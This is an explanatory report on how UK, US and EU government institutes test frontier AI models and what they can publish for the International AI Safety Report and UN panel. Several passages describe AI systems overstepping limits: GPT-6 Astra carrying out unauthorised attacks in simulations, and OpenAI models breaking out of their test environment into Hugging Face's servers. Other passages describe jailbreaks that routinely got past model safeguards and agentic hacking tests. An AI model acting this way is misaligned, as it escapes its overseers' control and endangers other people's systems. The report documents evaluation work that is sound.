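# How government tests of frontier AI models reach the International AI Safety Report and the UN scientific panel

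## The institutes that test models and the bodies that assess the science

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Since late 2023, several governments have set up institutes that test these models for dangerous abilities, such as those in hacking or biology. Over the same period, two international bodies have begun to assess the science of AI for governments: the International AI Safety Report (the Report), led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN panel). Neither body tests models itself, so they can use the institutes' results only if those results reach them in a form they can cite.

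### What a test is

Institutes mostly measure what a model can do. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) wrote in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* that its evaluations aim to measure capabilities that may pose risks. In the simplest kind, the model answers a set of questions, as in an exam. AISI keeps a private set of more than 280 open-ended biology questions on topics such as experimental design, laboratory technique and interpreting the output of computational tools. To establish a human baseline for comparison, AISI also gave the questions to people with PhDs in the field or equivalent experience, who scored 38%.

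The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which sums up two years of testing, compares models with a baseline of 38%, the score of PhD holders. Models from 2022 scored 0.4 below the baseline. Models first beat it at the start of 2024, and by 2025 the best were 0.6 above it. These figures must be fractions of the baseline, since a score 40 percentage points below 38% would be negative. The best models in 2025 therefore scored about 61%.

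A model that answers such questions well knows a lot of biology, but that doesn't establish whether it would help somebody do harm. AISI warns that its evaluations leave out some of the factors that determine real-world impact, and it thinks it may be underestimating the most that models can do. Some of its other tests are closer to practice. In one study, people with no scientific background wrote laboratory instructions for recovering a virus, some with the help of frontier models and some with only the internet. The odds of writing a workable set were 4.7 times as high with the models (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). AISI also puts models into simulated computer networks to see how far they get, and has experts try to get around models' safeguards through prompting. Its testers had found a weakness in the safeguards of every system they had tried.

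Once a company has released a model, an institute can test it much as any customer could. Before release, the model is on the developer's own computers, so an institute can test it only if the developer grants access. Some tests need the developer's help even after release. To find out what a model could help a malicious user do, a tester may want a version without the filters that block harmful requests, which customers do not get. An institute doesn't need permission to test an open-weight model, because the developer publishes the trained parameters for anyone to download.

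In the United States, this access depends on voluntary agreements. According to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026), Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed in May 2026 to let the government evaluate their models before deployment, while Anthropic and OpenAI renegotiated their 2024 agreements. Such agreements also affect what the institute may tell the public afterwards.

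### The institutes and their network

The UK set up the first of the institutes. On 2 November 2023, the second day of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, the government turned its four-month-old Frontier AI Taskforce into the AI Safety Institute. The UK government's announcement, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, promised tests of new models before and after release, for a range of risks that extended to social harms. In February 2025 ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* attributed the change to a sharper focus on national security and crime. At the same time, the institute gained a criminal misuse team that works with the Home Office.

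By late 2025 AISI had studied more than 30 frontier systems, and its standing has risen since. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million for its testing, its research and its work on technical standards. A month later, on 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that AI might be nearing the point where it develops with little or no human involvement, a view he had formed partly from talking to AISI. As the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) recounts, he offered companies its independent evaluations and other countries its expertise, and said AISI would publish details of proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting. He also had it publish the letter in which its directors had briefed him, which de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), in *Letter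 to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, signed. AISI's first audience, in other words, is its own government, and that audience does not have to wait for publication. (Which part of the government it belongs to is oddly hard to establish. Its own website places it in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and the AI Security Institute's page on GOV.UK places it in the Cabinet Office.)

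The Commerce Department created the American counterpart, the US AI Safety Institute, in November 2023 at President Biden's direction. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained at the time that governments had used national security as a pretext for "censorship and regulations" (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher to Direct Federal AI Safety Org*). In autumn 2026 the center became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super Intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI. The center's assessments of models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Z.ai carry the name CAISI.

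The centre is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes it as industry's main point of contact in government for testing. The centre makes the voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that could threaten national security, giving priority to cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It also assesses adversaries' AI systems, including for back doors, and represents the United States abroad in opposing regulation that the US government considers burdensome. AISI's stated mission does not include a similar duty to defend its country's industry.

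CAISI has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News. It has no permanent director. One left within days of being hired in April 2026, the next resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST is now filling in. Two former officials told the AP anonymously that a White House office had asked CAISI staff to report to it informally. Some critics fear that findings could be softened to suit the industry as a result, while others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and money.

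CAISI has also published less. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relayed a Wall Street Journal report from June 2026 that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on model reviews while they put a new executive order into effect. In August members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped. The pause does not cover everything, so the AP slightly overstated it in November when it wrote that the centre "has stopped publishing its research". NIST is taking comments until 22 February 2027 on the centre's draft guidance for measuring how much AI helps people do things they otherwise could not. NIST also lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that Z.ai released on 16 June 2026 and that CAISI could test without any agreement. The exact scope of the pause is unclear.

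AISI and CAISI both belong to an international network that launched in San Francisco on 21 November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. It had ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the network also dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presented the change as a new focus, with the UK as coordinator.

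The network still has ten members, who met in Seoul in 2026 and completed their first guidance on best practice. The guidance advises outside evaluators on method, such as how to choose a benchmark, how to make two evaluations comparable, and how to get the best performance out of a model before concluding that it cannot do something. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) also describes essays by individual members. In one, the Canadian institute recommends that evaluators share as much as possible about an evaluation's purpose and method, but hold back material such as test questions on chemical or biological weapons and successful tricks for getting past safeguards. Institutes therefore leave some material out of their publications because it could be misused, whatever a developer might prefer.

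### How the Report is made

The Report also dates back to the 2023 Bletchley summit, where governments agreed to support a shared scientific assessment of advanced AI. The UK commissioned Bengio to lead it. The first full edition appeared in January 2025 and the second on 3 February 2026. Between the two, the same team issued shorter Key Updates because the field changes a lot within a year.

Independent experts write the text, and Bengio leads the work as chair. An Expert Advisory Panel with representatives from governments, the European Union, the OECD and the UN advises him, shapes the scope and reviews drafts. Australia's member was Liming Zhu, a research director at the national science agency CSIRO. Australian contributors from outside government included the Gradient Institute and Good Ancestors Policy, according to *International AI safety report 2026* by the country's Department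 of Industry, Science and Resources.

IISD, a Canadian research institute that follows UN processes, lists 28 countries, including China, on the advisory panel for the 2026 edition. The list doesn't include the United States, which took part at Bletchley and is home to most of the leading developers, or the UK, which commissioned the work.

The UK's influence comes by another route. The secretariat of the Report, the main international synthesis of AI safety science, is part of AISI, which has tested more than 30 frontier systems. The Report's writers do not necessarily see AISI's unpublished results, because the secretariat can run the drafting process without passing on what developers shared in confidence. A finding that readers cannot look up would also be out of place in a document whose claims rest on citations.

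The Report covers general-purpose AI, and mostly its risks: malicious use, malfunctions, and broader effects on jobs and human autonomy. According to the Australian department, it makes no specific policy recommendations. But IISD summarises it as recommending several layers of safeguards and calling for stronger critical infrastructure, so a description of good practice can evidently be read as a recommendation. The Report highlights several practices, including the evaluation of models for dangerous capabilities, which is the institutes' own work.

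### The UN panel

The UN panel is newer and covers a wider subject. The UN Secretary-General's High-Level Advisory Body on AI recommended it after spending nearly a year mapping gaps in the global discussion and concluding that the discussion needed a common factual basis. Member states took up the idea in the 2024 Global Digital Compact. The General Assembly established the panel on 26 August 2025 by Resolution 79/325 and appointed its members in February 2026.

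The UN panel has 40 members. Minkara (2026), of the UN's information centre in Washington, says they come from universities, companies, civil society, governments and international organisations. They serve from 12 February 2026 to 11 February 2029 and must write an annual report for the UN on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, a much broader remit than Bengio's. The panel's reports also have different readers, because they go to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum of governments and others that the same resolution created. The UN set the forum's first meeting for July 2026 in Geneva.

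The members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI first met in person in Madrid in April. The panel launched its first report, which it called preliminary, on 1 July, less than five months after the members' term began.

For the International AI Safety Report, governments appointed advisers to Bengio, who leads a separate group of writers, while the General Assembly appointed the UN panel's experts directly. Both bodies assess existing research and say how far it can be trusted, much as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does without running its own climate experiments. A synthesis of published research will not include a model's ability to help with a cyberattack if the model's maker and a government institute both know about it but neither has published it.

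### Three ways to cite an institute's finding

A finding from an institute can become citable as an institute report, an institute paper or a developer-reported result.

Institute reports appear under the institute's own name. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the AI Security Institute (AISI) found that the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well at hacking tasks as closed models released four to seven months before them, whereas through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. In the US, NIST lists CAISI's evaluation of several DeepSeek models and a pre-deployment test that the US and UK institutes ran together. Institute reports do not always identify the models. In the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, also an institute report, AISI says it does not aim to compare particular models or developers. The 61% in biology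 is a pooled result that shows how well the best model did without naming it.

An institute paper is a research paper with at least one author from an institute. AISI's large experiments on how conversational AI persuades people appeared as an institute paper in *Science*. Papers are the easiest form for a body that synthesises research to handle, because they normally set out their methods in full and, at a journal like *Science*, have been reviewed by outside referees. But they are slow to publish, and researchers tend to write them about general questions, such as how models persuade, rather than whether a particular model due out next month is safe to release.

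A developer-reported result is a government test result made public by the company that built the model. When a developer releases a model, it usually publishes a system card, a document describing the model's tests and safeguards. The card may include the developer's account of what an institute found, often in a few sentences. Readers may be unable to check this account against the institute's own, because the institute may not have published one. This form of reporting matters a great deal for tests before release, and it matters more while CAISI's reports are on hold, because unless CAISI's staff write a paper, the developer's summary may be all that outsiders can cite.

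## What the agreements with developers let an institute publish

A company that gives a government tester an unreleased model will usually want some say over what happens to the findings. An ordinary research contract would cover who owns the results, whether the company sees a draft before publication, what counts as confidential, and whom else the tester may tell. AISI and CAISI have presumably agreed on such terms with the developers, but neither has published a contract that contains them. Outsiders have to rely on policy statements, non-binding memoranda, press releases, and the institutes' published results.

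### The British policy and memoranda

The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* argued that governments should provide "publicly accountable evaluations" because developers' own safety research follows no common standard. It added that only governments can test for some national security risks, since the work requires very sensitive knowledge. These arguments are in tension, because an outside check on companies is most useful when the public can read it, but tests that draw on secret knowledge of weapons are among the hardest to publish.

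By February 2024 the promise had narrowed. In a statement of its approach to evaluations, the AI Safety Institute (2024), as AISI was then called, said it aimed to publish "a select portion of our evaluation results", with restrictions on proprietary, sensitive and national-security information. It also kept the details of its methods confidential to prevent manipulation, presumably by developers who could otherwise prepare a model for the test. The policy sets no minimum, such as a headline score for each model tested, so AISI can largely decide how much to publish.

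In the same statement, AISI described itself as a secondary check and not a regulator. It does not declare any system safe or guarantee that its feedback to developers is accurate, and it leaves release decisions to the company. Publication therefore matters more for AISI than for a regulator. If a developer disregards a worrying result, AISI has no formal power to stop the release, and outsiders can object only if they know about the result.

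The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) has published three memoranda with companies. All three cover testing only briefly, although the terms of AISI's access ought to be in such agreements. The *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025) is mostly about using AI in public services and supporting the British economy. Only one paragraph mentions AISI, and in it the two sides agree to continue their research on the capabilities and security risks of AI systems.

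DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) goes slightly further. It provides for a possible "technical information sharing programme" and for work to improve knowledge of model capabilities and risks across government, so OpenAI evidently expected some information to be shared beyond AISI. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025), which runs for 36 months, is the most specific of the three. Google DeepMind agrees to give AISI priority technical access to its frontier models and to exchange information about signs of accelerating progress, economic effects and emerging security risks. The data-handling clause covers privacy law and personal data but not test results.

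None of the three memoranda has a clause on who owns AISI's findings, showing drafts to the developer, publication, or passing results to another government. They are voluntary and not legally binding. They are also "without prejudice to" any binding agreements, so they don't affect any contract between the two sides. This wording doesn't prove that such contracts exist, but it would be surprising if companies had given a foreign government early access to their most valuable products without one.

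Ministers have not supplied the missing details. In January 2026 the technology minister Kanishka Narayan was asked in a parliamentary question whether AISI had received the same early access to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta as it had to Google DeepMind's Gemini 3. Narayan replied that the government does not give a "running commentary" on models being tested (Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*). Two months later, in reply to a question about procurement, Narayan referred to the memoranda on GOV.UK for "the full details of these agreements". The memoranda are there in full, but they don't contain the terms of testing.

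The refusal to say which models AISI has tested has an awkward consequence for anybody who wants to use its results as evidence. If there is no AISI result for a model, a reader cannot tell whether AISI tested it and found nothing of note, found something and withheld it, or never had the model at all. (In 2024 AISI said it lacked the capacity to test every released model, so the last of these is quite possible.)

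What the AI Security Institute (AISI) has published is better evidence of its freedom to publish than the memoranda are. It has posted evaluations of named models from OpenAI and Anthropic, including one of a pre-release snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5. So whatever AISI has agreed with Anthropic, it can publish some findings from early access and name the model. In September 2026 it also reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. This unflattering result is weaker evidence about the agreements, because AISI may not have needed OpenAI's permission to test a model that was already on sale. The posts also can't show how often developers asked for changes or delays, or whether any developer has a veto that it rarely uses.

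AISI shares findings with other governments. According to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*, it uses findings from its evaluations in its everyday work with companies, national security partners and "international counterparts". The closest of these counterparts is the United States. In 2024 the two countries signed a memorandum to develop tests together, share information and exchange staff, according to the Commerce Department's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety*. AISI's summary of the deal also included sharing access to models.

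The UK's memorandum with Australia is looser. The Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026) describes an aim to share information on emerging capabilities and risks, and on good practice in testing. That could cover anything from a general warning to a specific score. In each case the recipient is another government, which can keep the information secret, unlike a body writing a public report.

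### The American agreements

In August 2024 the US institute signed separate memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI. The agreements, which NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* called the first of their kind, gave the institute access to the companies' major new models before and after release. NIST announced them without publishing the text, so the public doesn't know what, if anything, they say about ownership, drafts, confidentiality or onward sharing.

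The agreements have been renegotiated, so even a copy of the 2024 text would now be out of date. The new versions, which a spokesperson described to Axios as "updated MOUs", reflect the commerce secretary's directives and the president's AI Action Plan. It is also not public whether they give CAISI more or less freedom to publish.

NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, which announced the May 2026 agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, gives some details of the testing. Developers often give CAISI versions of a model with the safeguards reduced or removed. Evaluators from other parts of the government may take part, and they give feedback through a CAISI-convened task force on AI and national security. The agreements also allow testing in classified environments. These arrangements let officials share results quite freely within the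 US government, but each makes the results harder to release outside it. Officials would have to clear a result from a classified setting before anyone published it, and a score from a model without safeguards does not describe a version that customers can buy.

NIST listed the purposes of the agreements as information-sharing, voluntary product improvements, and a clear understanding within government of AI capabilities and international competition. The list did not include informing the public, although CAISI's director at the time, Chris Fall, described the work as in the public interest. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of leading models not yet released, but it has published far fewer under its own name.

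Within a week, the announcement had been removed from the Commerce Department's website. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) reported that the link first led to an error page and later to CAISI's home page. The text is still in NIST's email bulletin, so the deletion hid little, but it suggests that the programme's public records are not very secure.

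The developer may end up publishing what came of an institute's tests, as happened in 2025 after CAISI and AISI worked together to find security weaknesses in systems from OpenAI and Anthropic. NIST (2025) mentioned the work in a short notice and referred readers to the two companies' blog posts for the resulting improvements, while AISI published its own post about the collaborations. Because both institutes were dealing with the same companies over the same work, CAISI's brevity was probably at least partly its own choice, though the companies may have set different terms for each institute.

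In June 2026 President Trump added to the secrecy with Executive Order 14409, which gave agencies 60 days to create a process for designating "covered" frontier models and a voluntary framework for reviewing them before release. Officials may classify the benchmarking process, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). The White House finished the framework around the start of August and went through it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and other companies. Forlini reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) that the White House had no plans to publish the framework, so only companies that might take part would know the details.

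The nonprofit Protect Democracy used the Freedom of Information Act to ask four federal bodies for the text of the framework, the legal authority for it and the names of the participants (*Combined FOIA Requests*, 2026). It sued on 1 September. According to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, the two sides reached an agreement that month, but the government then declined to produce the key documents.

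The government's reply of 30 October came with an index of the records it was withholding. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes 30 records totaling 60 pages, which the government withheld in full. One is the seven-page framework itself, dated 31 July, and another is a draft executive order. The other 28 are messages to AI companies identifying "trusted partners" who could use a covered model before its general release.

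A lawyer at Protect Democracy told the court that the White House had reportedly acknowledged in August that the framework was not classified (El-Mallawany, 2026, *Declaration of Deana El-Mallawany in Support of Plaintiff's Motion*). But in October the government withheld it partly under Exemption 1, which protects classified national security information. Either the framework's status changed in between or the August account was wrong.

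This lawsuit concerns the framework, and the requests did not go to NIST or ask for CAISI's agreements with developers. The requests and the lawsuit have produced an index of the framework's documents, but not their text.

The secrecy also affects the UK. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists as unknown whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, AISI could lose early access to the leading American models regardless of its own memoranda, or need the US government's permission for it. Wider sharing of unpublished results looks unlikely in any case. At a summit in India in February 2026, the US delegation's message included "the rejection of global governance", according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026).

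### The legal route in the European Union

The European Commission, also a member of the network, can legally require developers to cooperate rather than rely on their goodwill. The EU's AI Act applies to companies that offer general-purpose models on the EU market, wherever they are based. The Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for these models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model or appoint independent experts to do so, and restrict a model's sale or have it withdrawn. Under Article 92, it can ask for access through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code. A company that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

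These powers secure access, but the Act doesn't oblige the Commission to publish the results of an evaluation. Article 78 also requires the Commission, and everyone else involved in applying the Act, to respect the confidentiality of what they obtain in that work. It protects interests such as trade secrets and source code, inspections and investigations, public and national security, legal proceedings, and classified information. Officials may request only data that is strictly necessary and must delete it once they no longer need it.

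Article 78 does not ban publishing results, either. Its wording is broad enough to cover measurements made by the Commission's own testers, but to keep a given score confidential, the Commission would still need to connect it with one of the protected interests. That would be hard for a score on a general hacking test once the model is on sale and any customer can run a similar test. The Commission has had its enforcement powers for only four months, so there is little record of how it applies the article.

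The article also allows the Commission and member states to exchange confidential information with regulators in other countries if they have an arrangement that guarantees adequate confidentiality. A scientific advisory body is not a regulator, so neither Bengio's team nor the UN panel would obviously qualify.

Article 2 of the law excludes research, testing and development activity that takes place before a model goes on the market, which is when the institutes' agreements are most useful. Lawyers can dispute how far this exclusion covers a finished model in the weeks before its release, but that question doesn't arise when an institute tests the model before deployment under a voluntary agreement.

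| | Who owns the results | Developer's review of a draft | What is confidential | Sharing with other governments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's 2024 policy | No rule | No rule | Proprietary, sensitive and national-security information; details of methods | AISI plans channels to international partners |
| UK memoranda with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind | No clause | No clause | No clause on test results | No clause |
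| CAISI's agreements with five developers | Text secret | Text secret | Text secret | Text secret; other US agencies may take part in tests |
| US framework for covered models | Text secret | Text secret | Text secret | Unknown; Conner asks whether it bars sharing models |
| EU AI Act | No rule | No right to approve a draft | Trade secrets, investigations, security, legal proceedings, classified information | Allowed with foreign regulators under a confidentiality arrangement |

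### Outside auditors under the White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord that also brings in outside auditors. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* lists four layers of oversight, including internal and external audits, and reports that the White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force. The White House has since set a deadline of 31 December for the companies to hire their outside auditors.

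None of the press summaries of the terms mentions a promise to publish the auditors' findings. An auditor hired by a company normally reports to that company, and under a voluntary accord nobody could force the company to release the findings. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president praised the arrangement as a way of working with companies instead of regulating them. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, described the terms more bluntly as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

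Published audits would also provide a different kind of evidence from an institute's tests. An audit of internal controls can establish whether a company followed its own procedures, such as running the safety tests it had promised before release, but it need not include the results of those tests. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said at the signing that the public needs confidence that the technology works as intended. Audits would probably do little to provide that confidence if only the company and perhaps the government could read them.

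### Trade secrets, dangerous detail and national security

The restrictions in AISI's policy correspond to three reasons for secrecy. How long a restriction lasts and who can lift it depend on which reason applies.

Trade secrets belong to the developer, which can waive its claim at any time, as companies do when they describe a government test in a system card. Before a release, a model's existence and performance can be commercially sensitive, since rivals could use the information to time their own launches. Much of this sensitivity ends on the day of release, when customers start to measure the model themselves, but information about how the company built it may stay valuable for years. A bad score is not a trade secret just because it is embarrassing. Because the contracts are secret, nobody outside can check whether they make this distinction.

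Dangerous details, such as a working method for getting past a model's safeguards, become riskier to publish after release, because many more people can then use the model. The developer's consent doesn't reduce that risk. However, an institute can usually publish the finding without the dangerous details. For example, the public can learn something important from a report that testers got past a model's safeguards in six hours, even if the report doesn't explain how. Once the developer has fixed the weakness, the institute may be able to describe the method too.

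The government decides whether to impose or lift secrecy on national security grounds. Test results could reveal what its experts know about weapons, which attacks worry them, or how American models compare with Chinese ones. This reason for secrecy is the hardest for outsiders to judge, because the evidence for it is usually secret too. In the Protect Democracy case, the government warned in a letter that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security", and Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on that argument in the documents it reviewed.

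The government withheld the 28 messages about trusted partners on grounds of both national security and commercial confidentiality. It explained that the names came from confidential customer lists that companies had submitted for national security purposes. When a company gives commercial information to a security programme, the government can therefore gain a second reason to withhold it, which the company could not remove by itself.

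Some secrecy is unrelated to the agreements with developers. AISI keeps its methods confidential so that its tests keep working, which is a good reason to withhold the questions but not the scores. The US government withheld the framework partly under an exemption for internal advice and presidential communications, which protects officials' discussions but not facts about a model.

These objections usually don't rule out publishing a short result about a model that is already on sale. If AISI reports that a named model completed a simulated attack on a corporate network, it doesn't reveal how to carry out the attack, and a well-equipped customer could have found out the same thing. The difficult cases are unreleased models, versions without safeguards, and tests that draw on classified knowledge. Those are also the cases in which an institute can learn things that other researchers cannot.

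### The argument over voluntary access

Defenders of confidential testing point out that, outside the EU, a developer can usually refuse a government test, and some have been reluctant to allow them. In 2024 Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, told Politico that companies could not jump through hoops in every jurisdiction and that Meta's main relationship was with the US institute. A company that expects bad results to be publicized has a reason to offer less access, or to offer it too late to matter. Defenders think a confidential test is still worth having because the developer can fix the problem and the government can prepare for it.

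There is some evidence that the access is valuable. CyberScoop reported that during the joint work in 2025, government testers found a way past Anthropic's safeguards so serious that the company rebuilt the safeguards' whole architecture instead of patching the flaw. Anthropic concluded that deeper access could help government testers find more sophisticated vulnerabilities, and credited governments with expertise in areas such as cybersecurity and intelligence analysis. Outside researchers with only the public product might well have missed the weakness.

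But this example supports temporary secrecy better than permanent secrecy. Anthropic described the episode publicly once it had made the repair. Security researchers have long reported flaws privately, given the company time to fix them, and then published. An institute could promise a developer the same time to fix a problem without letting the developer decide whether the public ever hears of it.

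Critics object to leaving that decision with the developer, because the developer has an interest in what is published. A company will be more willing to describe weaknesses it has fixed than ones it has not. If it chooses which government findings appear, the published ones will tend to be reassuring, even if they are all true. Readers cannot correct for this bias because nobody publishes the number of findings left out.

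More than two dozen organisations from the left and the right urged the White House to release the secret American framework, according to Semafor. Their letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), warned that a lack of accountability would be inconsistent with democratic values and would probably reduce public trust. Protect Democracy raised the possibility of favouritism. It cited Wall Street Journal reporting that the president takes a personal interest in how much companies donate to his political causes, and argued that the public cannot tell whether donations affect how the government treats a model. The group offered no evidence that any test result had been influenced, though secrecy would make such evidence very hard to find.

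One objection to publication is that it could expose the tests or help attackers. El-Mallawany cites an August 2026 essay by Jake Taylor, whom the declaration describes as CAISI's founding director. Taylor argued for public, standardised testing tools and held that the value of trusted, independent standards outweighs any asserted risk of disclosure. His argument probably goes too far for tests on biological weapons, but it is more persuasive for ordinary software security, where there is a recent precedent. In July 2026, models in internal testing at OpenAI broke out of their test environment and into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face and independent evaluators published detailed accounts of the incident within weeks.

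Another reply, that governments would lose their access if they insisted on publishing, has become less convincing for the United States. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend worldwide access to its two most advanced models within 90 minutes, and it did not lift the controls until 30 June. OpenAI also agreed, in informal talks, to limit its forthcoming models to partners the government had vetted. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* therefore calls the framework "voluntary" in name only. A government with that much leverage could probably also get developers to accept publication of a few basic results. It may prefer not to, because it would then have to publish findings that are awkward for American companies or for itself.

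AISI, unlike CAISI, regularly publishes results on named models, and developers have kept working with it. Google DeepMind promised it priority access in December 2025, and Microsoft began a testing partnership with it in May 2026. Developers evidently tolerate a fair amount of publication, even from AISI. The argument that institutes must be discreet to get access should apply more strongly to AISI than to CAISI, because the UK has no comparable hold over companies based in California. In the United States, officials' decisions now seem to be at least as large an obstacle to publication as anything the companies have asked for, and a better contract with developers would not remove that obstacle.

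## Results published on named models

In late 2024 the British and American institutes jointly tested two models before release, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, and published long technical reports on both. Each report names the model, describes the tests and gives the scores. Since then, the American institute, now called CAISI, has mostly reported on Chinese models that anyone can download. AISI, the British institute, has kept publishing results on closed models, whose developers do not release the trained parameters.

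### The joint tests of late 2024

Anthropic released an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 22 October 2024. US AISI and UK AISI published a summary of their tests, *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, and a full technical report on 19 November. They had shared their findings with Anthropic before the release, at least four weeks before the public saw them. The tests covered biology, hacking, software and AI development, and the strength of the model's safeguards. The institutes compared the upgraded model with the previous Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview.

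In the hacking and software tests, the model worked as an agent. The testers' program sent it a task and a list of tools, the model replied with a command, and the program ran the command on an isolated virtual machine and sent back the output. This went on until the model solved the task or ran out of steps. In the hacking tests, the institutes counted a task as solved if at least one of ten attempts succeeded. This is a reasonable standard because an attacker who fails to break into a computer usually finds out at once and can try again.

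The hacking tasks were "capture the flag" challenges, in which the model has to find a string of text hidden in a target system. AISI took 15 of its 47 tasks from a public competition and had experts write the other 32 privately, so that models were less likely to have seen their solutions in training. The new Sonnet solved 90% of the 29 tasks at the level of a technical person without security skills, and 36% of the 14 at the level of a security apprentice. The best comparison model solved 82% and 29%. The US institute used 40 public challenges from a benchmark called Cybench and got the opposite ranking, with the new Sonnet solving 32.5% and the best of the other models solving 35%.

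These percentages come from small sets of tasks, so they are less precise than they look. On the 14 apprentice tasks, 36% is five tasks and 29% is four; on the 40 Cybench tasks, 32.5% is 13 and 35% is 14. The apparent disagreement between the institutes is therefore one task in each direction. In the technical report, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) drew error bars on the scores and warned that the scores could not support a reliable comparison between models.

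Only the US institute published biology results. It gave Sonnet 1,166 multiple-choice questions from LAB-Bench, a public benchmark of practical tasks such as interpreting DNA sequences and troubleshooting laboratory procedures, and compared the answers with those of PhD-level experts. Sonnet was significantly weaker than the experts on three of the five sets of questions, about equal to them on reading tables, and slightly better on DNA and protein sequences when it had software tools. AISI also assessed biology, but stated that it was "not publishing its findings in this domain at this time". The US results don't make up for the missing findings, because the US institute tested ordinary research skills and left out knowledge of biological weapons.

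On safeguards both institutes published bad news. They tried jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model answer requests it should refuse. The US institute got past the safeguards in most cases with jailbreaks that were already public, and AISI, which also used private ones, found that it could do so routinely. So within a month of the model's release, the public could read that its safeguards were easy to get around. (The institutes softened this by adding that other companies' systems had the same weakness, which was true.)

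OpenAI released o1 on 5 December 2024, and the joint report followed on 18 December. This time US AISI and UK AISI (2024) covered biology, hacking, and software and AI development, but not safeguards. o1 solved 45% of the Cybench tasks, ten percentage points more than the best comparison model. On AISI's challenges, it solved 79% at the easier level, against 90% for the best comparison model, and tied with it at 46% on the apprentice tasks. It solved half of AISI's software tasks, against 67% for the new Sonnet, and both models scored 2% on machine learning tasks.

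AISI again withheld its biology findings. The US institute added a check on its own method by converting 200 of the LAB-Bench questions from multiple choice to free response. Scores generally fell, so some of the earlier success must have come from having answers to choose from. Some wrong answers were very close, though. In one case, o1 gave the length of a DNA fragment as 380 when the answer key had 379.

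The o1 test also shows a weakness of testing before release. The institutes received an early version that lacked some of the safeguards OpenAI planned for the public one, and it had trouble using tools and formatting its output. The institutes adapted their software to these problems, but AISI still concluded that it couldn't determine the upper limit of o1's hacking abilities. A version without the tool and formatting problems might have scored higher on many of the tests.

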